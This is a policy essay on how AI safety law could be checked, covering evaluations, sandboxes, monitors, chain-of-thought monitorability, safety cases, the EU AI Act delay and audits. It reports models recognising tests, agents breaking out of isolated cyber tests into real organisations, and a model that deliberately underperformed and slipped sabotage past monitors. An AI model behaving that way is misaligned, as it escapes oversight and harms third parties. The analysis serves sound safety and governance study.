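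This problem already seems to interfere with testing. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, notes that some models can change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critic's account, says that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, got no meaningful results from one Anthropic model because it was too aware of the tests. Investigators could look for the software that Volkswagen used to recognise a test, but a language model that learned to recognise tests in training might contain no such code.

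### From scores to real danger

Leading models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, but making anything in a laboratory also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with the practical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other could also use the leading models of summer 2025 without their usual safety filters.

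Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though chance could also explain that. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

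This result does not rule out that the models help people succeed. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

This trial still comes closer than any written test to measuring the danger that a law on biological weapons would cover, though it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It was also too slow for any developer to repeat before every release. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

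### Tests that caused harm

In 2026 some evaluations of dangerous capabilities caused real damage. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

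A law that requires such tests therefore also needs rules for containing them. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations after the breaches, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company that has halted its tests can't meet a legal duty to run them, so it would have to hold back any release that depended on the results.

OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to build an evaluation of whether a model stays within its instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got the opposite ranking from a different test. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (TNW, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra attacked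 targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for Sol. Both results can be correct, because the tasks differed and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters. Under a law that required models to "stay within their authorised scope", Astra could therefore pass or fail depending on which test was used.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Supporters of testing can reply that a developer doesn't need an exact measurement before it acts. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. In September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and began a limited release of a version that refuses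 advanced cyber requests.

This moves the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the model isn't dangerous. Crude tests are more useful for showing this than for showing that a model is dangerous. If a model fails an easy version of a dangerous task after a serious effort at elicitation, it will probably fail the hard version too, so the tester can clear it without knowing its exact ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also records that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

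The approach gets harder to use once models pass the easy tests. The LessWrong critic who described Apollo's difficulty also discusses a programming test in which an Anthropic model made code run 427 times faster, when the threshold for concern was 100 times. The critic says Anthropic acknowledged a "gray zone" in which it could no longer simply rule out dangerous autonomy, and that it based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

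By then the tests can't show that a safe model is safe either. Suppose a law in 2025 had required proof that a model didn't double a novice's chances of success in the laboratory. The models would have failed, because the range that Hong and colleagues found extended to 2.62 times, although the best estimate was 1.4 and the main comparison found no benefit. Models would then refuse more legitimate questions from researchers, and customers might wait months for a harmless product. If no leading model can pass, the law covers roughly the same models as a compute threshold would, at much greater expense.

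The harm from a false alarm depends on what the law requires when a test result is uncertain. Requiring an extra filter or tighter security for the weights may be reasonable even if the alarm proves false, but a ban on release would be much harder to justify. OpenAI also chose for itself how much doubt was enough to act on. A less careful company with the same results could have decided that it had ruled the danger out. To prevent this, a legislature would have to specify how much doubt triggers the duty, and it would need a margin of error for that too.

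### Shared tools for testing

Government institutes are trying to make the tests more uniform. AISI maintains Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evaluations of AI agents lack standardisation, and cites AISI's toolkit for running them in sandboxes (computing environments closed off from real systems). After the incidents of 2026, a reliable sandbox matters for public safety as well as for repeatable results.

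The same report mentions work on agent hijacking at NIST, the American standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Hijacking tests measure how well a system resists attack, and a regulator could use them alongside tests of what a model can do.

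Shared software helps most with repeatability. Two laboratories that run the same Inspect evaluation with the same harness and effort setting should get similar scores, and if they don't, the cause is easier to find. Shared software can also help counter gaming. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, built EvalDetectBench to work with any Inspect evaluation, and they want developers to report how recognisable a test is when they publish its results. But the institutes would still have to agree on how to score cheating, and a legislature would have to decide how much help to a novice is too much.

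## Which technical safeguards could a regulator require today?

Capability tests help a regulator decide which models need safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's company policy, requires that before release, a model that reaches "High" capability have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A company can interpret that phrase for itself, but a regulator enforcing it would need to know whether such a safeguard exists, whether anyone has measured its effect and whether someone outside the company could check it.

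| Safeguard | Does it exist? | Has anyone measured its effect? | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of test environments | Yes | Partly, through attempted escapes | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | Yes, but not against the strongest attackers | Partly, through simulated break-ins | Yes |
| Filters against misuse | Yes | Yes, against known kinds of attack | Yes, with access to the filter |
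| Tiered access | Yes | Little public evidence | The rules, but hardly their effect |
| Monitoring of agents | Yes | Partly | Coverage and speed, but hardly the missed cases |
| Training for safe aims | Methods exist | Only by comparing models | No accepted test |

### Safeguards around the model

Isolation is the easiest of these to write into law. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that limit what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network controls that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. A legislature could require this in one sentence, and an inspector could check the network. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to get out, which gives some idea of how well the barriers hold. The company needed more than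 one attempt to build them. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that OpenAI had already tightened its research environments by mid-August, but in September an agent found a gap and queried a public chatbot.

Weights need protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Companies encrypt saved copies and limit who can reach them, and security auditors already inspect similar controls on other secret data. The difficulty is the level of protection needed. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends security that stops both well-funded attackers and AI systems that try to copy themselves out. It predicts that defence against the most capable attackers will take years and go far beyond what leading laboratories do. A law could require ordinary good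 security now and set a later date for the higher level.

Misuse filters are usually smaller models, called classifiers, that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic pays hundreds of outsiders to look for ways past its filters, and it set a goal of building an automated system that finds at least as much as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing the system with searches for weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters between April and September. The comparison measures how good the attackers are more directly than how good the filter is. Still, a regulator with access could repeat the attacks, and could more easily require a stated amount of testing than require that the model's remaining help with misuse be "negligible".

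Under tiered access, a company gives different customers access to different capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. An inspector could read the rules and test an account in each tier. Checking whether the company puts people in the right tier is much harder, and the overview gives no figure for how often it does.

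Monitoring covers what an agent does while it is running. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, since individually harmless steps can add up to an attack. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff see a likely breach of a critical security boundary and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

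A regulator could set requirements for a monitor's coverage and response time, then check them against the company's logs. OpenAI recommends keeping those logs in a form that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The logs contain no alerts for misbehaviour that the monitor misses, so an auditor would have to stage misbehaviour and measure how much of it the monitor catches.

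### Training a model to have safe aims

Alignment training tries to give a model the aims its developer intends, so that it won't attempt harm even where nothing would stop it. Much of this happens during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another model, scores each attempt. If the model can raise its score by cheating, training reinforces the cheating. OpenAI therefore recommends repairing faulty tasks and adjusting graders to penalise cheating. An inspector could confirm that a developer does both.

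No accepted test shows that the training succeeded. Developers can compare models, however. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cancelled the release of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did worse than Astra. It was less honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead without their permission. The tests were good enough for that decision, but they can't establish that the better model is safe. OpenAI wrote in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

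Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that a model with safe aims passes a test 99% of the time. If a model with dangerous aims would pass only half the time, a pass lowers the chance of dangerous aims from 10% to about 5%. If it would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6%. Nobody knows which pass rate is closer for real models with dangerous aims. Researchers can train a model to misbehave and see whether a test catches it, but a model that acquired dangerous aims by accident might act differently.

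A regulator could require a company to try to align its models and to disclose its test results. If the law required the models to *be* aligned, a court would have no way to decide whether they were.

### Astra's written reasoning

One way to narrow this gap is to read what a model writes while it works. Reasoning models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model is going to cheat, the plan may appear in this text, and a second model that reads it can flag the problem. OpenAI calls how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions "monitorability".

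When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. The trade site Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, explains that OpenAI tested monitorability both under ordinary conditions and while pushing the model to evade its monitors. When pushed, Astra could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

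This may be partly because Astra is a looped Transformer, which runs its internal state through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning before it outputs any text. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about what other companies would build once the technique became common.

OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results came from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and judged it better aligned than Sol overall. But monitoring worked less well on Astra, so if the flags in the coding simulation came from monitors that read the chain of thought, Astra's lower count could partly mean that it revealed less.

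If a law passed in the summer of 2026 had required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning, OpenAI could have complied fully in September and still got less protection from the monitoring than in August. A better law would also require developers to keep the reasoning readable. Three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed called on it to preserve monitorability, and the company agreed that this "requires an industry-wide commitment", as Financial Express reports in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. By December, OpenAI's leaders had proposed common capability limits, with monitorability as the main criterion for passing the first one, but they left open how the limits would be enforced, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

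A regulator could impose a narrower rule today by forbidding developers to show graders a model's chain of thought. If graders can see it and mark down incriminating passages, the model may learn to leave them out while still misbehaving. An auditor could check compliance by reading the training code. OpenAI accidentally let graders see the chain of thought while training some of its recent models. It concluded that the mistake had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

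### How a safety case works

Since no single safeguard is enough, a regulator has to judge whether several of them together make a model safe. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use safety cases for this, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case starts with a claim, gives an argument for it, supports each step with evidence and states what would defeat it. Here is an invented one for a training run:

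- **Claim:** During this run, the model will not damage any computer outside the company.
- **Argument:** The model can't reach outside computers. If it did reach one, the monitor would raise an alarm and staff would stop the run in time.
- **Evidence:** The cluster has no connection to the internet, and in 100 trial runs the company's strongest models got out once, through a gap that engineers have yet to close. The monitor caught 190 of 200 staged attacks, and in drills staff stopped the run within 30 minutes.
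- **What would defeat it:** Someone finds another gap in the isolation, an attack could do its damage in under 30 minutes, or the new model's reasoning is harder to read than that of the model in the staged attacks.

On these figures, the isolation fails in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 5% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05%, or one run in 2,000. But a model capable enough to escape the isolation may also be better at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor missed half the attacks by escaped models, the chance would be ten times as high. A reviewer should therefore examine how the safeguards' failures are related as carefully as the evidence for each safeguard.

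OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It said the documents would ideally amount to full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star" because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI did not specify there that the requirement should be legal, but earlier that month its global affairs chief, Lehane, had asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

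Under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, adds that auditors must have enough access to check the case, and that the company must be ready to pause every affected run if a new flaw invalidates it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model's release would need a separate safety case. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following them all would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

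Critics object that a regulator may be unable to judge a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) supports using safety cases but lists the capacity to review them as an unsolved problem, along with immature methods and the lack of any reliable way to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems. Supporters can reply that the developer bears the burden of proof, as it does when a test result is uncertain, so the run stops if the case doesn't persuade the regulator.

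This reply works when a safety case has an obvious gap, such as a missing test. It is weaker when the case is long, polished and wrong, because the regulator has to find the mistake. A regulator that can't find it must either trust the company or refuse every run. Outside specialists could help, and Redwood Research's review shows that they can examine a company's evidence on a narrow question. But a full safety case contains dozens of such questions, and the company controls most of the evidence.

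### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the protections each would require, including safeguards that did not exist yet. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. It committed instead to publish a safety roadmap and externally reviewed risk reports. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, arguing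 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's old policy had problems besides competition. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that, by Anthropic's own account, the policy had not produced agreement on how much risk its models posed, and that the question was especially unclear in biology. He thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers goals that the company aims for but does not guarantee.

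A law could solve the competitive problem by binding every developer at once, which may be why both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for one. But it would not settle how dangerous a model is or which protections are enough. Requiring each company to follow its own published policy would not help much either, because the company could rewrite the policy. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

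In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic decided when to pause and can decide when to resume. If the 2023 commitment had been a law, a regulator would have had to prove that the protections were inadequate for a danger that Anthropic and outside experts could not agree on how to measure.

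## Why did the EU postpone its rules for high-risk AI?

The EU made safety duties binding before anyone had agreed how to check compliance. Its rules for high-risk AI systems were to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect that moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Of the two, only the late standards could be due to missing techniques, and standards can be late for other reasons too.

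### What a standard adds to the law

In European product law, the legislature states its requirements in general terms. Private standards bodies then write harmonised standards, which turn the requirements into something a company can check. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses its own method must typically prove that it protects people at least as well, as Pouget explains in *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards* (2023).

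Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Suppose a program chooses which job applicants to interview, and 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. A program that rejects everybody is right about 900 people, so it is 90% accurate but useless. A program that picks 80 of the suitable applicants and 120 unsuitable ones is right about 860 people, so it is only 86% accurate, but an employer would much prefer it. A standard on accuracy therefore has to establish how much each kind of error counts.

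The standard also has to specify what the test data should look like, including who decides whether an applicant was "suitable", and what score is high enough. For robustness, it must list the changes the program should withstand, such as spelling mistakes, an unusual layout or hidden text that an applicant adds to fool the software. One pass mark probably wouldn't suit both a hiring program and a medical scanner, so the standard might tell each company how to choose its own. An assessor would then have to judge whether the company had chosen well.

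### Pouget's warning

Pouget, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted in January 2023 that anyone could write such standards for neural networks, the technique behind most recent advances in AI. These systems fail in ways that testers don't anticipate. An image classifier may learn to recognise the background instead of the object, or rely on patterns of pixels that people can't see. Researchers discovered the second fault only when somebody thought to test for it. Users got ChatGPT to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, although OpenAI had tested it to prevent that. Pouget concluded that any set of tests for accuracy or robustness would probably have significant gaps.

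Pouget described three possible outcomes. The standards bodies might write weak standards that rely on flawed tests, which would let dangerous systems onto the market. Their standards might instead be too vague or not be finished in time, leaving assessors and authorities to decide case by case, slowly and inconsistently. Or the EU might accept that complex systems could not meet its requirements and keep them off the market. He thought the first outcome might be the most likely if the standards bodies, in which industry has a large say, did the work alone.

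Events came closest to Pouget's second outcome, since most of the standards were unfinished when the rules were due to start. But he expected the rules to apply anyway. The EU postponed them instead, so companies can keep selling systems that his third outcome would have kept off the market.

The missed date doesn't prove that Pouget was right about the cause. He also overstated the difficulty when he wrote that no suitable best practices or tests existed. An employer can measure a hiring program's errors on past applications, even if the test misses some rare faults. Pouget accepted that imperfect tools could be enough for "narrow, low-risk applications". Hiring isn't low-risk, but it is narrow, so his argument is weaker there than for a chatbot that people can ask anything.

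### One standard in three years

On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The AI Act, which entered into force only in August 2024, was still a proposal then, so the experts began work on standards for a law that could still change. The Commission later amended its request to fit the final law.

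The first draft standard to reach public consultation covered quality management. Longterm Wiki dates this to 30 October 2025, more than 29 months after the request and only nine months before the rules were to start. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, which was out by the end of July 2026. It had no special legal effect until the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. That citation made it applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

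The law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. This means the internal procedures a company uses to design, test and document its products and correct their faults. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance. The maker of the hiring program could follow EN 18286 fully and still not know whether 86% accuracy was enough.

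When the Commission cited EN 18286, none of the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems had a harmonised standard. These requirements include risk management, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that the standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, was still a draft in mid-2026. Makers of regulated products will also have to wait for standards that combine the AI requirements with existing product law. The Commission is to request these standards, which should build on the general AI standards, most of which don't exist yet.

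### A start date that depended on the tools

The European Commission first suggested a different kind of postponement. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in November 2025, would have started the duties some months after the Commission confirmed that companies had adequate support. The duties would have started on a final date even without that confirmation.

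| Type of system | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

If the Commission had confirmed the support on 1 March 2027, the rules for hiring programs would have started on 1 September. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have changed their start date, because the final date would have come first. The support could consist of harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or guidelines. The Commission might therefore have started the duties without a standard on accuracy.

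*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes disagreement over the timetable. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates for the high-risk rules to depend on standards and official guidance. Telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for fixed dates and proposed the two that the EU later adopted. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about any delay, and other non-governmental organisations said the timetable did not need revising.

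In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of making the Act easier to apply but objected to several changes packaged with the new timetable. One change would have let a company stop registering a system in a sensitive area once the company had decided for itself that the system wasn't high-risk. That decision can take a system out of the postponed rules altogether, and without a public record an authority might never think to question it. The legislature kept the registration duty in a simpler form.

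In the adopted text, the European Union cites legal certainty as a reason for fixed dates and tells the Commission to have the support ready in time. Fixed dates do give companies more certainty, since under the proposal the maker of a hiring program might have had only six months' notice. The proposal also gave companies a reason to delay the standards, because they send experts to the committees that write them, and slow drafting would have postponed the companies' own duties. But fixed dates prevent the rules from starting earlier if the tools are ready sooner, and they don't ensure that the tools will be ready on time. If there is still no standard on accuracy in December 2027, the EU will have to apply the rules without one or postpone them again.

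### Why the tools were late

The order in which the standards appeared gives Pouget some support. A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, and writing one requires no discoveries about neural networks. It makes sense that the committee could finish this standard before settling how to test a system for robustness.

Immature science explains the rest of the delay less well. Programmers have kept logs for decades, yet the logging standard was late too. The quality management standard took more than two years to reach public consultation, even though companies in many industries already used similar standards.

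European standards are slow in every field. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian news report, says they take about six years on average, and that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut this to four. EN 18286 became applicable less than three and a half years after the Commission's request, so the committee was quick by European norms. But the EU had left only three years and ten weeks between the request and the original start of the rules, which is shorter than even the proposed four-year average.

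Governments were also late, for reasons that had little to do with AI research. Member states were slow to appoint enforcement authorities and to set up the system for approving assessors. The Commission did not publish draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk until 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). That was less than 11 weeks before the rules were to start, and companies could not prepare properly without knowing whether the rules applied to them.

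Industry pressure probably shaped the EU's response to the delay more than it caused the delay. Several business groups had asked for a later start, and the postponement was part of a wider campaign to cut the cost of EU law. The Commission estimated, as Niestadt reports, that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million in administrative costs. Dropping companies' duty to train their staff in AI would save more, about €223 million a year, although that duty did not depend on any missing standard. The Commission proposed these changes without a formal impact assessment, arguing that they were technical.

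The legislature argued that complying without standards would cost companies too much, not that it would be impossible. The same regulation contains a new technical duty that applies even without a standard. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. The provider has to keep up with the state of the art and show that its measures work. The comparison is limited, because this duty is much narrower than the high-risk rules and few people dispute the harm. Still, the EU was willing to let authorities judge technical measures case by case when it considered the harm urgent.

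The EU therefore missed its 2026 date mostly because of slow procedures and an unrealistic timetable. Pouget's explanation may matter more for the standards on accuracy and robustness. He will have been too pessimistic if the committee publishes usable tests for them before December 2027, but largely right if it only instructs companies to choose "appropriate" tests.

Outsiders can't easily tell where the work is heading because all unfinished standards projects are confidential, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It objected that CEN and CENELEC need not publish the minutes of their meetings or the names of participants, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests, according to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates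 transparency in AI standards process*. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. It was still open in May 2026, when she wrote to thank the Commission for its detailed reply (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

The Commission's October proposal would require more openness and wider participation. It would also let companies use some intermediate results to show compliance before a standard is final. That could help with the 2027 deadline, but Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, and consulting more people may take time.

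### Systems sold before the new dates

The delay will affect some people long after December 2027, because the high-risk rules generally don't apply to systems already on the market when they take effect. The European Union clarified in the same regulation that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one copy before the date can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements.

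A company that first sells its hiring program in November 2027 could sell the same program to hundreds more employers in 2030, and applicants would have none of the Act's protections against an inaccurate or biased high-risk system. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to comply from the start. For listed uses, the postponement therefore exempts up to 16 months' worth of new products, as well as delaying the rules for everyone else. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply to these products.

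The exemption ends if the company makes a significant change to the system's design. Most software changes often, so many exempt systems may lose the exemption within a few years. But the rule gives a company a reason to keep an old design, even when a redesign would make the system more accurate. There will be disputes about what counts as significant, such as when a company retrains the same program on newer applications. According to Mondaq, it is also unclear whether the postponement covers systems that public authorities operate.

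## What can an auditor check when no standard defines a pass?

An audit needs criteria, and most of the European harmonised standards that would supply them don't exist yet. American governments have started calling for AI audits anyway. That may make sense, depending on whether the auditor examines the company's procedures, its claims or the safety of its systems.

Without an agreed measure of safety, an auditor can still check whether a developer followed its own procedures and whether its claims are true. If a developer promises to test every model for biological risks before release, an auditor needs only the policy and the records to check whether it ran the tests. If the developer also reports that its monitor reviews all of its agents' work, an auditor can compare the agents' logs with the monitor's, and might find that the monitor reviewed only 90% of the work. An auditor would need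 an agreed measure to certify that the model was safe, and capability tests are still too error-prone to provide one.

### A ratio with no minimum

New York City's law on hiring software requires a measurement but sets no pass mark. Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, an employer may not use software to help choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category:

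impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the selection rates are 0.3 and 0.5, and the less favoured group's ratio is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The employer publishes that ratio and can keep using the software. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no obligation when an audit finds a disparity, although laws against discrimination still apply.

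The city could have adopted 0.8 as the minimum ratio without any new research. American employment regulators have long used that figure as a rule of thumb, treating a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination.

It would have been a crude pass mark, though. With only ten applicants in each group, selecting three from one and five from the other also gives a ratio of 0.6, but chance could easily explain a difference of two people. Software that picks applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large sample and be useless to the employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. If the software shortlists both groups equally and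 recruiters then reject most of one group, an audit of the software alone would miss the disparity.

Few employers published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check whether 391 employers had posted an audit and the required notice to applicants. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. An employer can conclude that it doesn't need an audit because its recruiters make the real decisions, and an outsider can't tell whether it is right. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which might mean that the software was fair or that employers with worse ratios didn't publish them.

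The city's enforcement agency also had trouble identifying violations. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one. The agency struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

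The city had no list of the employers it was supposed to check. Measurement was not the problem, since anyone can divide one selection rate by another. Requiring employers to declare that they use hiring software would have helped more than a better metric.

### Audits of frontier developers

Illinois passed the first American state law that requires audits of frontier developers. California has passed two laws about auditors. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 promised to bring in outside auditors voluntarily.

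| Scheme | What the auditor reports on | Criteria | Access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law's safety duties | The law, the company's own framework and general auditing standards | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Risks of an AI system, if a company asks | Methods the auditor proposes to the state | No legal right | The company, at market rates |
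| California AB 1405 | Controls a company needs to comply with state law | Recognised standards, where they exist | No legal right | Usually the company |
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work "as intended" | None in common yet | Not specified | Not specified |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits from 2028. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with these duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

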